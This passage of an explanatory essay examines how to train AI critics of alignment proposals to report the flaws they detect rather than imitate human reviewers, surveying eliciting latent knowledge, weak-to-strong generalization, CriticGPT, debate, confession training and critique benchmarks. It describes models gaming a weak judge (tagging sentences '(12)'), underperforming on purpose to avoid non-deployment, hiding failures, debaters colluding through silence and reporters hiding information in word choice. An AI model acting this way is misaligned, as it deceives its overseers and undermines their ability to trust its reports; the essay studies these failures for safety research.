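(student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) ÷ (accuracy with correct labels − supervisor's accuracy)

If the supervisor gets 60 per cent of answers right and the large model trained on correct answers gets 80, a student that gets 70 has recovered half the gap. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would also get 60 and recover none of it.

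Students almost always outperformed their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. The researchers then added a loss term that encouraged the student to keep its own confident answers even when they contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical share recovered from about 25 to nearly 80 per cent. Larger students also repeated fewer of their supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to learn them. These results are substantial evidence against the idea that training on flawed labels must produce a simulator of whoever wrote them.

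Results were worse on other tasks. On chess puzzles, students with the weakest supervisors recovered almost none of the gap. Burns and colleagues also trained students to predict which of two chatbot responses people would prefer, which is the usual job of a reward model. The students typically recovered only about 10 per cent of the gap and almost never more than 20 per cent. These results were among the poorest, which is discouraging because this task is the closest of the three to how developers train critics.

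Burns and colleagues, who discuss the human simulator by name, also found direct signs of copying. Students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. If a supervisor is right 60 per cent of the time and the student agrees with it 75 per cent of the time, at least 15 per cent of the student's answers must repeat the supervisor's mistakes. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it started fitting the supervisor's errors. Stopping at peak accuracy would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap on the language tasks, but finding the peak requires correct labels.

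### When the mistakes are easy to predict

How much a student copies seems to depend on the kind of mistakes in the labels. In one experiment, Burns and colleagues gave the supervisor a subset of the student's features, so that the student could reproduce its judgements exactly. The student did barely better than the supervisor. When they instead placed the same number of mistakes at random, the student did much better than its labels. In another test, they put all the mistakes on the longest questions, and the student learned these errors much faster than those of an ordinary weak model.

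Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, analyse this mathematically for linear models, where training on a mixture of labels has the same effect as mixing the trained students. In their main case, the student can represent only some patterns. Its error is a fixed minimum plus the part of the supervisor's error that falls within those patterns. The rest of the supervisor's error disappears in training. In one example, two sets of supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other, which is worse than the supervisors it learned from. Li and Cai also prove that unlabelled data can't always show which situation a developer is in, although some correct labels can.

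This matters for critics because language models can represent human opinions very well. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that their large models had never specifically learned to imitate small ones, whereas future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say. A critic will also have read many peer reviews before being trained to write one, so human simulation could be easier to learn than their results suggest. Burns and colleagues also note that their models had probably seen many of the test tasks discussed in ordinary text, which may have made the right answers easier to elicit. A critic looking for a new flaw in a new proposal lacks this advantage, because its training text won't have discussed that flaw.

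Other work since 2023 has mostly confirmed that students can beat their supervisors, but has added conditions. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) links the size of the gain to how similar the supervisor and student are, and Li and Cai cite it as evidence that the gain depends on the two having complementary knowledge. The same paper mentions an early trend for models trained on more data to make mistakes more like people's, which would be a problem for human supervisors. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) warns on theoretical grounds against training for too long, in line with the drop in accuracy that Burns and colleagues saw. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, training on weak labels does not converge on the right answer. *Trust Functions*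 (2026) reports that students with weak supervision still lag behind models trained on correct labels.

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) let the strong model identify when it needed the weak supervisor's labels, and this worked better than existing methods. That result would be hard to explain if strong models simply became copies of their supervisors.

In practice, training on flawed labels tends to produce something between a direct translator and a human simulator. A critic would probably copy a mistake like Objection C, because reviewers make it about many proposals in much the same words. If almost no reviewers ask who labelled the test statements, the critic could also learn from their reviews to leave that question out.

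None of these experiments trained a critic of alignment proposals, and most used questions with a fixed set of answers, where a model can't leave something out unnoticed. Burns and colleagues suggest checking their results by having children of about eight or nine supervise the strongest models, which would replace a small model's mistakes with human ones. Researchers could run a similar test for critics by training a strong model on reviews by first-year students, then counting how often it repeats the students' misunderstandings and how often it points out flaws they missed.

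## What changes to training would favour a critic that reports what it finds?

In the honesty-probe example, a critic receives a score of 1.50 for filing flaw A (too few test cases) and objection C (the method will not scale), but 0.50 for filing flaw A and flaw B (the probe may track the annotators' beliefs). Some remedies change who scores the critique or how much the scorer knows. Others keep the scoring but penalise the kind of computation that a human simulator needs. The supporting experiments mostly involve code, word counts and arithmetic puzzles, so applying their results to alignment proposals takes some extrapolation.

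### Planting the flaws

A planted flaw is one inserted on purpose so that someone other than the reviewer knows the right answer. Suppose a researcher writes the honesty-probe proposal herself and puts in flaws A and B. She knows that both are real and that objection C doesn't apply. If she gives +1 for each real flaw and −1 for each false one, a critic that files A and B scores 2, and one that files A and C scores 0. Only 30 per cent of reviewers would accept flaw B, but that no longer affects the score because the researcher assigns it.

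Christiano and colleagues suggest the same for the vault. The human operator who tries to fool the observer would also label the result, so a reporter that copied the observer would be penalised every time the trick worked.

McAleese and colleagues did this with code when they trained CriticGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into answers that ChatGPT had written, and explained each bug as if they had caught it in code review. The researchers asked them to check that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. They didn't strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find. Each contractor then ranked three AI critiques of the code they had altered, along with a fourth critique made from their own bug descriptions. Knowledge of the inserted bugs therefore reached CriticGPT only indirectly, through a reward model trained on the rankings of the people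 who had inserted them.

The human reviewers in the comparison reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example. Contractors who didn't know where each critique came from still preferred the AI critiques more than 80 per cent of the time on code with planted bugs. McAleese and colleagues estimate that an untrained critic would need roughly 30 times as much pre-training compute to match CriticGPT at finding these bugs.

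The best evidence that planting flaws itself helps comes from critics that McAleese and colleagues trained only on unaltered code. These critics did much worse on both planted and naturally occurring bugs, although the team measured this with GPT-4 rather than human raters. The team suspects that raters agreed less often when they had no known bug to check against, which made the reward model worse. That explanation concerns noisy ratings rather than ratings biased towards what people expect, so the result is a good reason to plant flaws but weak evidence that doing so prevents human simulation in particular.

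An answer key covers only planted flaws, so raters still have to judge anything else the critic says. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques making more claims were more likely to catch the planted bug and also more likely to contain trivial complaints and invented bugs. They could adjust this balance after training by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of *r* + *λn*. Here *r* is the reward model's score, *n* is the number of passages the critique marks as faulty, and *λ* is a setting the researchers choose. Across the four settings they tried, the average critique marked two to five passages. They don't know which setting would be best for training other models.

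In the honesty-probe example, *λ* would act as a bonus for each point filed. With reviewers' ratings as the score, a bonus of 0.50 would raise the expected reward for flaw B from −0.40 to 0.10 and for objection C from 0.60 to 1.10. The critic would now mention flaw B, but only because the bonus led it to file every point.

People can then remove invented points from the list. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone, and their critiques contained fewer invented ones. This works when people can tell which points are invented. Reviewers of the honesty probe would be more likely to delete flaw B than objection C.

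Planted bugs also differ from the ones that models produce naturally. McAleese and colleagues used short pieces of code and did not study complex bugs spread over many lines. Flaw B is closer to those complex bugs, because no single sentence in the proposal is wrong.

A critic might learn to report flaws only in proposals that look tampered with. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which reviews the entries to a 2022 contest for solutions to the vault problem, describes a similar risk in training reporters in simulated worlds where the developer knows every answer. A reporter that translates directly in the simulation might not do so outside it.

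Christiano and colleagues object more fundamentally that the extremely thorough human simulator also passes this test. It finds every trick a person could play unless the predictor itself has missed it, and in that case the direct translator gets the answer wrong too. The two reporters therefore score the same on every training case. Similarly, a critic could learn to find every flaw a skilled researcher might plant and still omit one that depends on concepts researchers don't have.

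That would be a serious problem for a critic far more capable than its developers. But a critic with this problem would still be much better than one that files A and C. Human concepts are easily enough to describe flaw B, and probably most flaws in current proposals, so for now the objection only slightly weakens the case for planting.

### Giving reviewers more help

Planting flaws takes skilled labour for every example. Developers could instead leave the proposals unchanged and help reviewers judge the critic's points, for instance with an AI assistant that explains how a probe of the annotators' beliefs would score on the test. If this raises the acceptance rate of flaw B to 0.85, as a more convincing critique could, the honest pair earns 1.60, compared with 1.50 for A and C.

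The margin is small. If reviewers agreed with flaw B 75% of the time, the human simulator would still earn more reward, because reviewers agree with objection C 80% of the time.

Help of this kind can change reviewers' minds a good deal. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on a large set of ChatGPT training answers, most of them not code, that a contractor had rated flawless. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24 per cent of these cases agreed that there was a problem bad enough to lower the rating substantially. Without a critique, second contractors gave similarly poor ratings to only 6 per cent of "flawless" answers. The comparison somewhat favours the critic, since the 24 per cent covers only answers where it had flagged a problem, and some critiques may have led contractors to see problems that weren't there. McAleese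 and colleagues warn that critics could remove some human biases from the ratings while adding consistent new ones.

Relying on the assistant is also circular because the assistant is itself a critic. If it leaves out flaw B, the reviewers never get the help they need to accept that flaw.

Christiano and colleagues imagine AI assistants that do science much faster than people, and assume that these assistants honestly report whatever they discover. They use "doing science" to mean everything people do to improve their understanding, from reading books to running experiments. An operator who had learned enough this way could play tricks that nobody could have understood before. A reporter limited to the old human concepts would miss these tricks and score lower.

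Christiano and colleagues object that gradient descent may need fewer resources to learn something than science needs to explain it. Their example is a future version of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Training it to predict how a protein folds might take far fewer resources than training a model that can also explain why. They want a solution that adds only a little to the resources needed to train the original system. Within that limit, the assistants may manage to explain only part of what the system has learned. A bad reporter could then reason with the best understanding people had reached and leave out the rest. A critic trained on many papers might likewise learn to predict a proposal's failure from signs that researchers would need years to put into words.

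"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers a method called imitative generalization. Instead of relying on science to improve people's model of the world, it would search directly for the change to that model that lets them predict best. But the resulting model might have no variable for the diamond, and then nobody could use it to tell whether the diamond was safe.

Many entrants in the 2022 contest proposed AI assistants anyway. The Alignment Research Center replied that the human simulator it worries about already imitates the end point of a process in which people use each AI to help train the next. It concedes that a simulator this elaborate might be too slow or complex for training to find, or might be right about everything.

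Other entrants suggested training on a series of increasingly careful judges and hoping that the reporter would extrapolate to the truth. The Alignment Research Center answers that the reporter might only learn to simulate a judge slightly better than any in the training data, who could still miss some kinds of tampering. In that case, a critic of alignment proposals would simulate an excellent review panel, which would be much better than simulating an ordinary one but still worse than direct translation.

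### Paying an opponent

An assistant helps reviewers accept flaw B, and an opponent could also help them reject objection C. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a judge, and each earns reward by persuading the judge.

Suppose a second critic earns a point whenever it persuades reviewers that one of the first critic's objections is mistaken. Against objection C, it could quote the sentence in which the team limits its claim to one existing model. If this cuts C's acceptance rate from 0.80 to 0.20, the expected reward for C falls from 0.60 to −0.60. Filing A and C now earns 0.30, less than the 0.50 for filing A and B, even though reviewers are as doubtful about flaw B as before.

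A critic that could choose how many points to raise would still raise only flaw A, for a score of 0.90. The opponent therefore also needs a reward for naming flaws the first critic left out. Under the same scoring, the opponent gains from naming flaw B only if reviewers accept it more than half the time after hearing both sides.

Marie_DB, in online comments defending a safety plan based on debate, gives two reasons to expect judges to cope. First, judges only have to evaluate flaws that a superhuman debater has found, which is probably easier than finding them. Second, in recursive debate, judges rule on just one subclaim, which the debaters choose because one of them expects to win on it.

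Two debaters might still collude by both keeping quiet about a flaw. Marie_DB points out that a silent debater gives up reward it could earn by speaking. If developers could verify that a debater had little to gain from other strategies, that would be some evidence against collusion, but nobody knows yet whether any of the suggested ways of verifying it will work. The argument also depends on the judge, because a debater loses no reward by staying silent about a flaw the judge would never accept.

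Some experiments have found that debate helps people answer questions more accurately, but McAleese and colleagues note that these experiments mostly used multiple-choice questions about short science fiction stories the judges hadn't read. A debater can settle many such questions by quoting the story, but quoting the honesty-probe proposal can't settle what the probe has learned.

Debate has another known weakness, the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* describes how one debater can break an easy question into many hard subclaims, so that the other debater can't find the faulty one even when it knows there is one. For example, a defender of the honesty probe might support it with 100 technical claims about the model's internal activity, one of which is false. The opponent knows the conclusion is wrong but can't show the judge where the mistake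 is, so it loses.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a protocol that changes the opponent's job. One system, the prover, breaks the question into subclaims, and its opponent, the estimator, only has to assign a probability to each one. The prover then chooses a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

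For example, the estimator could give each of the 100 claims about the probe a probability of 0.99. If the claims are independent, the probability that all of them are true is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. The estimator can therefore give the conclusion a low probability without identifying which step is wrong.

The drawback is that some sound arguments may not succeed. The protocol is useful only when an argument is stable, which means roughly that small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims don't change the conclusion much. The 100-claim argument is unstable, because raising every probability from 0.99 to 1 takes the conclusion from 37 per cent to 100 per cent. According to *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, an honest estimator can still win against an incorrect argument that isn't stable. But a critic with a correct objection might lose if the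 objection rests on a long, unstable chain of reasoning. An objection based on Flaw B should avoid this problem, since the case for it takes two or three steps.

Christiano and colleagues believe that even if someone fixed debate's other problems, it would not solve the vault problem, for the same reason that AI assistance would not. The judge can only reward what the debaters can explain in the time available.

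### Rewarding confessions separately

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward honesty independently of the main answer. After answering, the model is asked for a confession, a second output that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, explains whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. A separate reward model scores the confession only on completeness and accuracy. This score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so a model that admits to cheating keeps whatever reward it gained by cheating.

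OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way, and the ML Safety Newsletter reports that confession training made up 25 per cent of the process. On tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4 per cent of cases on average. That figure appears to be a share of all responses, including those where the model behaved well. If the model broke instructions 40 per cent of the time, for example, it would have left 11 per cent of its violations unconfessed.

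A critic could make the same kind of confession. Developers would tell it to report every serious flaw, let it file its critique, and then ask whether it had left anything out. An honest confession would mention flaw B.

In the experiment most relevant to this idea, OpenAI used the same weak judge to score the model's answers and its confessions. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" after a sentence that didn't have 12 words. As training went on, the judge caught fewer and fewer failures in the letters, but the confessions got more accurate, until the model admitted to nearly 100 per cent of its failures.

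*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains when a model does better by admitting a fault than by hiding it, which can be expressed as follows. Let *q* be the chance that the judge accepts an honest admission, and *d* the chance that the judge notices a dishonest confession. If the confession earns 1 when it satisfies the judge and 0 otherwise, admitting earns *q* on average and hiding earns 1 − *d*, so admitting is better when *q* is greater than 1 − *d*. In the paper's example, the model could fool the judge half the time, so it does better by confessing honestly if the judge accepts an honest confession more than half the time. The judge is likely to do so when the fault involves a word count, because even a poor judge can check a sentence once the model points out that it is too short.

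Flaw B is much harder, because a judge who wouldn't think to ask who labelled the test statements would almost never notice that the confession didn't say. If *d* is 0.02, confessing is the better strategy only if the judge accepts the admission more than 98 per cent of the time. A judge with the same doubts as the human reviewers would accept it far less often.

OpenAI also argues that telling the truth is usually easier than making up a coherent story that gets past the judge. This is plausible for a model that has to explain away a hacked test, but a critic that omitted flaw B doesn't need a story, because it can list the two points it filed and call the critique complete.

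Developers could raise *d* by training on proposals with planted flaws and giving the judge the answer key. But the judge would then know only which flaws were planted, not which ones the critic detected. If the judge penalised every planted flaw missing from the confession, training would mainly reward finding more flaws or guessing at them, which would be useful but wouldn't train the critic to be honest.

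It's also unclear how much confession training has improved honesty so far. Barak and colleagues compared confessions from before and after a newer round of training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to state outright that it had failed an instruction and less likely to say it was unsure. A model could change in this way by becoming more thorough without becoming more honest. They report that the remaining failures come more often from confusion than from deliberate misbehaviour, and a critic that never noticed flaw B would also be confused in this sense.

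On one test the confessions seemed to get worse. The model had a reason to do badly on purpose, because it had been told that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50 per cent. After training, it often admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't explicitly give this reason. Barak and colleagues describe most of these as borderline cases. They also accept that a model might confess honestly to the questions people ask, "but not to questions we did not know to ask for", which is a very important limit for critics.

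One attraction of using confessions to get at latent knowledge is that the model that confesses has the same weights as the model that answered, and can draw on the internal activity that produced the answer, including reasoning it never wrote down. Barak and colleagues have not yet measured how much this helps.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) separates the honest output further by training an honest persona in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers switch off while the main model writes its answer. Training the persona therefore can't change the main model's behaviour, so developers can make the persona as suspicious or long-winded as they like. Confession training adjusts the weights the model uses for everything, so in theory it could make the model worse at its ordinary work. *Split Personality Training* also mentions encouraging earlier research in which models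 that learned to admit factual mistakes on simple questions later admitted hidden objectives in adversarial tests. For a critic, the adapter could hold a second reporter that comments on a finished critique. This reporter would still need a training signal that favours direct translation, which the adapter doesn't provide.

### When nobody rewards admission

Training an honest critic for something else could make it less honest. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, using a puzzle in which a model must combine four numbers to reach a target. The model first learned from examples that admitted failure. Further training then rewarded only correct solutions.

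The researchers repeated this training 20 times with a small model. By the end, the model solved between 34 and 49 per cent of the puzzles, depending on the run, and admitted between 26 and 90 per cent of its failures. On average, the admission rate fell slightly, from 68 to 63 per cent, but in half the runs it ended higher than it started. Training for correct answers didn't reliably teach the model to hide its failures, and how many it admitted after a given run depended largely on chance.

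Very small differences were enough to change a run's outcome. In the most extreme of eight tests, Feng and colleagues restarted training ten times from the same halfway point, changing only the random sampling that followed. The final admission rates ranged from 11 to 88 per cent. Changing how the computer grouped its calculations, which alters only the rounding, had a similar effect.

In one experiment, the starting examples included a harmless phrase, "Thanks for the question," without any rule for when to use it, and its frequency after training varied from zero to 90 per cent. When a marker in the prompt determined whether to use the phrase, 19 of 20 runs followed the rule perfectly at the end of training. This suggests that developers should state explicitly when a critic must report something, and not rely on an honest habit surviving training.

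Feng and colleagues also made admission more consistent by penalising the model for drifting from its original behaviour on failed answers. The penalty lowered task performance in the smallest models and slightly raised it in a larger one. The method preserves existing honesty, so it wouldn't help a critic that started out as a human simulator. The puzzles are also far simpler than research proposals, and a model that stayed silent may not have noticed its mistake. Even so, the results are a good reason to train a critic several times and measure what it reports in each run.

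### Penalising the wrong kind of computation

Christiano and colleagues also try penalising some feature of the simulator's computation. When two reporters have otherwise equal loss, training should favour the one with the smaller penalty.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* first considers penalising complexity. This could favour a direct translator over a human simulator, because the simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while the translator only has to identify how each human concept appears in the predictor's model. The penalty can fail when the predictor is very large. If the predictor represents a room as a collection of atoms, the translator needs a complicated definition to count the people inside, and that definition can grow with the predictor. The simulator doesn't have to grow, because the human it models stays the same. The penalty looks even weaker for a critic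 built on a language model, since the model has already learned from its training text how reviewers think and write.

A penalty on computation time has a better chance. The simulator must work through a person's reasoning for every question, whereas the translator can look up conclusions that the predictor has already reached. The penalty fails if looking them up means reading a vast number of variables while the human reasoning is quick to imitate. Christiano and colleagues can't rule out a clever set of training questions that would make translation faster than simulation, and they find this penalty more hopeful than their others. A developer training a critic would need proposals on which reviewers' reactions take a lot of computation to predict. Objection C would be no use, because predicting that reviewers will like it takes almost none.

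The third penalty falls on reporters that rely on variables the predictor computes late. A direct translator can stop as soon as the predictor has worked out that a thief takes the diamond, but a human simulator needs to know what the camera will show, and the predictor computes the video last. The counterexample is a thief who tampers with the camera first and decides later whether to steal anything. Once the thief controls the camera, people will believe the diamond is safe either way, so a human simulator can say it is safe before the predictor has worked out whether that is true.

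This penalty seems to transfer badly to critics. The reviewers' evidence is the proposal itself, which the critic has from the start. A human simulator could predict the usual objections from the text early, while a direct translator would need the critic's own assessment, which comes later. Penalising late variables might therefore favour the human simulator.

Christiano and colleagues also suggest penalising a reporter for giving inconsistent answers to similar inputs. Reviewers could check for the same inconsistency after training.

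The 2022 contest brought in 197 more proposals. The Alignment Research Center awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 to entries that it thought got past every counterexample listed by then, but it also described new counterexamples to the winners.

One family of entries, which earned only honourable mentions, would reward a reporter that can give different answers about two identical videos, since a direct translator can do this but a human simulator cannot. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations a person would think possible. Its answers vary without becoming more honest. Similarly, a developer who rewarded a critic for varied critiques, hoping to get rid of stock complaints such as objection C, could end up with a critic that chose its stock complaints at random.

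A more promising group of entries would reward the reporter when its answers help a second AI, for example to guess the predictor's internal state. Random answers would be hard to use, but the reporter could hide information in its choice of words or in its answers to questions that nobody can check. Limiting the reporter to short, consistent answers makes this harder, and the Alignment Research Center gave prizes to entries that would fail only under further pessimistic assumptions.

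Another prizewinning approach is to train a series of reporters for gradually more powerful predictors. With a simple predictor, direct translation may be the easiest way to answer, and each later reporter would need only a small update to stay honest. The Alignment Research Center compares this to an optimistic view common among machine-learning researchers, that a system trained to be honest early will tend to remain so. But if a predictor develops a new way of representing the world, translating from it could require a large addition to the reporter, while simulating a human might require a smaller one. The updated reporter would then probably translate directly from the old representation and simulate people for the new one. A critic updated in this way could keep reporting flaws like B but leave out the kinds of flaw it had only recently learned to detect.

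## Do current models detect flaws that they do not report?

Rewarding a critic for honesty helps only if it has detected a flaw. There is a fair amount of evidence on how well models judge research and arguments, and some on errors that models detect but do not report. Few studies cover both.

### How well do models judge alignment work?

In TASTE, the benchmark that Baig and colleagues built from safety proposals, a model reads two proposals and predicts which one an experienced researcher preferred. The task doesn't require the model to identify flaws.

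Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety scored 135 proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussion, two researchers agreed on the better of two proposals only 53 per cent of the time, which is about chance. Afterwards, agreement with people outside the discussion rose to 68 per cent for judgements that a researcher held with strong confidence, but stayed around chance for less confident ones.

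Baig and colleagues then kept only the pairs where one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. That left 92 pairs, drawn from 50 proposals. They estimate 77 per cent human agreement on these pairs. In 50 of the pairs, another researcher had also scored both proposals, and agreement was 83 per cent.

Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 60 per cent. Every other model's score could have come from guessing, and the lowest was about 41 per cent. The margin of error is roughly ten points either way, so Fable 5's lead over the others is uncertain. Its score rose from 48 to 60 per cent when it had more time to reason, which is some sign of real judgement. It reached 69 per cent on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, which implies that it got most of the other 18 wrong. On those 18, models tended to favour whichever proposal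 answered the question more closely, against their instructions. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points.

The comparison with people is a little unfair to the models because the researchers discussed their judgements and the models didn't, as a reader pointed out in the comments under Baig and colleagues' study. One of the study's authors replied that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than *pairs* of researchers after a discussion. Another reader calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, and doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion.

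Choosing the better proposal also differs from finding flaws, because a model could detect every flaw in both proposals and still weigh them differently from the researcher. When Baig and colleagues analysed recordings of the discussions, they traced 21 per cent of the disagreements to how people weighed importance, tractability and novelty, and 23 per cent to different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise. Another 17 per cent arose because somebody had misread the proposal, and 9 per cent because somebody didn't know about earlier work. A critic could settle many disagreements in the last two groups by pointing to a sentence in the proposal or to an earlier paper.

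### Judging an objection that someone else has made

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes a second benchmark, LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), which deals more directly with criticism. It contains texts that argue for a position, critiques of those texts, and experts' ratings of the critiques. The topics include AI safety, decision theory and ethics. Nobody can look up the right answer to most of these questions, but Cooper and colleagues think that people can still judge whether a particular objection works. The experts rate how central the attacked point is to the position, how far the attack succeeds, whether the critique's claims are correct and how clear it is, and then give an overall score.

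One text contains an argument that supposedly derives an "ought" from an "is". The first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and the second is that all her beliefs are true. The conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts rated the strength of this objection 0, 0 and 0.1 out of 1. The premise only states a fact about what Aunt Dahlia believes. A better critique, which all three experts rated 1 for strength, is that the hidden "ought" is in the claim that all her beliefs are true.

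Claude Opus 4, an older Anthropic model, rated the strength of the bad objection at 0.9. Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, in which the model reaches the wrong conclusion without thinking very much. The objection sounds like one that people often make in this debate, but it is wrong here. A hasty judge would probably make the same mistake with objection C to the honesty probe (the method will not scale).

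Newer models do better. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports on a larger version of LMCA, with 1,461 critiques of 560 texts. LMCA makes up 60 per cent of the index. The rest comes from a test of whether a model's stated beliefs are consistent and a set of decision theory questions. In August 2026 Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6, on a scale where random guessing gets 0 and the estimated ceiling is about 91. Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024.

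Opus 5 also scored near chance on TASTE. The two tests differ in many ways, but one plausible explanation is that models are better at assessing an objection they are given than at judging a whole proposal. Opus 5 might well agree that flaw B (the probe may track the annotators' beliefs) is serious once a reviewer describes it, even if it had not thought of the flaw itself. Cooper and colleagues can also have a second model rate the arguments that a model comes up with itself, but they had not yet added those results to the index.

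For now, when a model's critique omits a flaw, the model may well have failed to detect it. That could change fairly soon, since Cooper and colleagues loosely expect models to start reaching LMCA's ceiling by about August 2027.

### Full marks for copying the raters

Both benchmarks score a model by how closely it matches people, so a human simulator that predicted the raters perfectly would get the maximum score. According to the research group Epoch AI, the LMCA score is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Cooper and colleagues estimate that the best possible ratings would score only about 85, because the human ratings are noisy. A model that scored 95 would presumably be predicting both the quality of the arguments and the raters' errors.

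A model that noticed a flaw the researchers had missed could receive a lower score for it, just as an honest reporter does when the labels are wrong.

The ceiling of 85 might even be too high for an honest judge. Cooper and colleagues estimated it from how much the experts agree with each other, and a flaw that every expert misses causes no disagreement. They did take the useful precaution of having the main rater revisit her biggest disagreements with the strongest AI judges, which gave the models some chance to correct her.

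Models could also score well in cruder ways. In LMCA, model-written critiques are disproportionately weak and the researchers' own long critiques are almost always strong, so a model could gain a lot by recognising the style. On TASTE, Baig and colleagues gave some models examples of the researchers' earlier choices. When the models explained their predictions, they often relied on simple rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher tended to like. This is explicit human simulation, though the task did ask the models to predict researchers' preferences.

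Better scores on these tests would therefore be encouraging evidence about what models can judge, but little evidence about whether they report those judgments.

### Comparing a model's verdicts with its critiques

To find knowledge that a model fails to report, researchers need a second way to detect it. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues used the model's own verdicts on whether a summary contained any flaws. They trained the same model to write summaries, give these verdicts, and write critiques. Because it learned all three tasks, they expected that any mistake it "knew about" when writing summaries would also be available to it when writing critiques.

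The model wrote two answers to the same question, and the researchers compared three ways of choosing between them:

- **Generation:** pick an answer at random.
- **Discrimination:** pick the answer that the model considers less likely to contain a flaw.
- **Critique:** have the model write a critique of each answer, ask a person whether each critique is valid and how severe the problem is, and pick the answer with the milder problem.

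If the model can explain everything behind its verdicts, choosing by critique should work as well as choosing by verdict. The discriminator-critique gap is how much worse choosing by critique works.

One way to score a method is to compare the answer it picks with a random one of the two, counting a tie as half a win. Picking at random scores 50 per cent. A perfect judge scores 75 per cent, because the random answer is the same as its pick half the time and worse the other half (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75). If a model's verdicts scored 65 per cent and its critiques 60, for example, the gap would be 5 points. Random picking and perfect judgement are only 25 points apart, so even a modest gap could be important.

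Saunders and colleagues repeated the measurement on four artificial tasks, where a program could check both the answers and the critiques.

| Task | What a critique has to identify | Discriminator-critique gap |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising one aspect of a text | A shortcoming that people consider valid | Positive |
| 3-SAT: making every clause of a logical formula true | A clause that is false | Positive |
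| Adding two six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value | Negative |
| RACE: multiple-choice reading questions | A wrong answer and the right one | Negative |
| Putting words in alphabetical order | A missing or extra word, or two words in the wrong order | Negative, according to the appendix |

For summaries, the gap between detecting flaws and reporting them was about the same in small and large models. On most of the artificial tasks it may have shrunk as models grew, but on RACE it tended to grow. Saunders and colleagues concluded that large models still have relevant knowledge they don't put into critiques, and that it isn't clear whether the gap can be closed in general.

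The negative gaps look odd because they mean that a model's critiques were a better guide to flaws than its verdicts. Saunders and colleagues suspect that their method favours critiques on easy tasks. A model that isn't sure about a sum can name a suspicious digit, and the checker then determines whether the critique is valid. The model gets no such help with its verdict. Writing a critique may also help the model by making it work through the problem in words. The researchers guess that the gap would turn positive if the model had to judge its own critiques without the checker, but they didn't test this.

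### What the summary gap might mean

The positive gap for summaries is the result closest to critiques of research, and it has several possible explanations. Some of the gap could come from clues that aren't flaws, such as a labeller's writing style, and some from the model naming the wrong flaw. When people saw eight critiques of each answer instead of one, they chose better answers, but their choices still seemed worse than the model's verdicts.

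Another experiment used pairs of summaries, one honest and one deliberately misleading, so the correct choice was known without anyone having to find the flaw. The researchers compared the model's direct verdict with a judgement based on its critiques. For the latter, they generated several critiques, kept the one the model rated most helpful, and used that rating as the judgement. The direct verdict was correct more often. Generating more critiques improved the critique-based judgement at first, but its accuracy levelled off below that of the direct verdict.

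This suggests that the model could tell something was wrong without saying what. But Saunders and colleagues warn that their helpfulness rating may favour nitpicks over serious problems. In one randomly chosen sample, the model wrote five critiques of a summary about Mike Pompeo's view of human rights, all about the word "principals", which should have been "principles". The labeller accepted three of them, and one got a helpfulness score of 0.73. Anyone can confirm a spelling mistake, so pointing one out is a very safe way to get a critique accepted, whatever else is wrong with the summary.

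A deeper problem with using verdicts to measure latent knowledge is that the model learned to give them from people's labels, just as it learned to write critiques from people's critiques. Saunders and colleagues say that their measurements would be especially unreliable if labellers systematically missed flaws. A model trained on such labels could learn to reproduce both the labellers' verdicts and their critiques. The measured gap between verdicts and critiques would then be zero, even if the model had internally represented a flaw that the labellers missed.

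A critic might leave out flaw B and also answer "no" when asked in the honesty probe whether the proposal has a fatal flaw, because the reviewers would say no. So a small gap between a critic's critiques and its probe answers isn't much reassurance, though a large one is a reason to worry.

### Critics that find what the verdict missed

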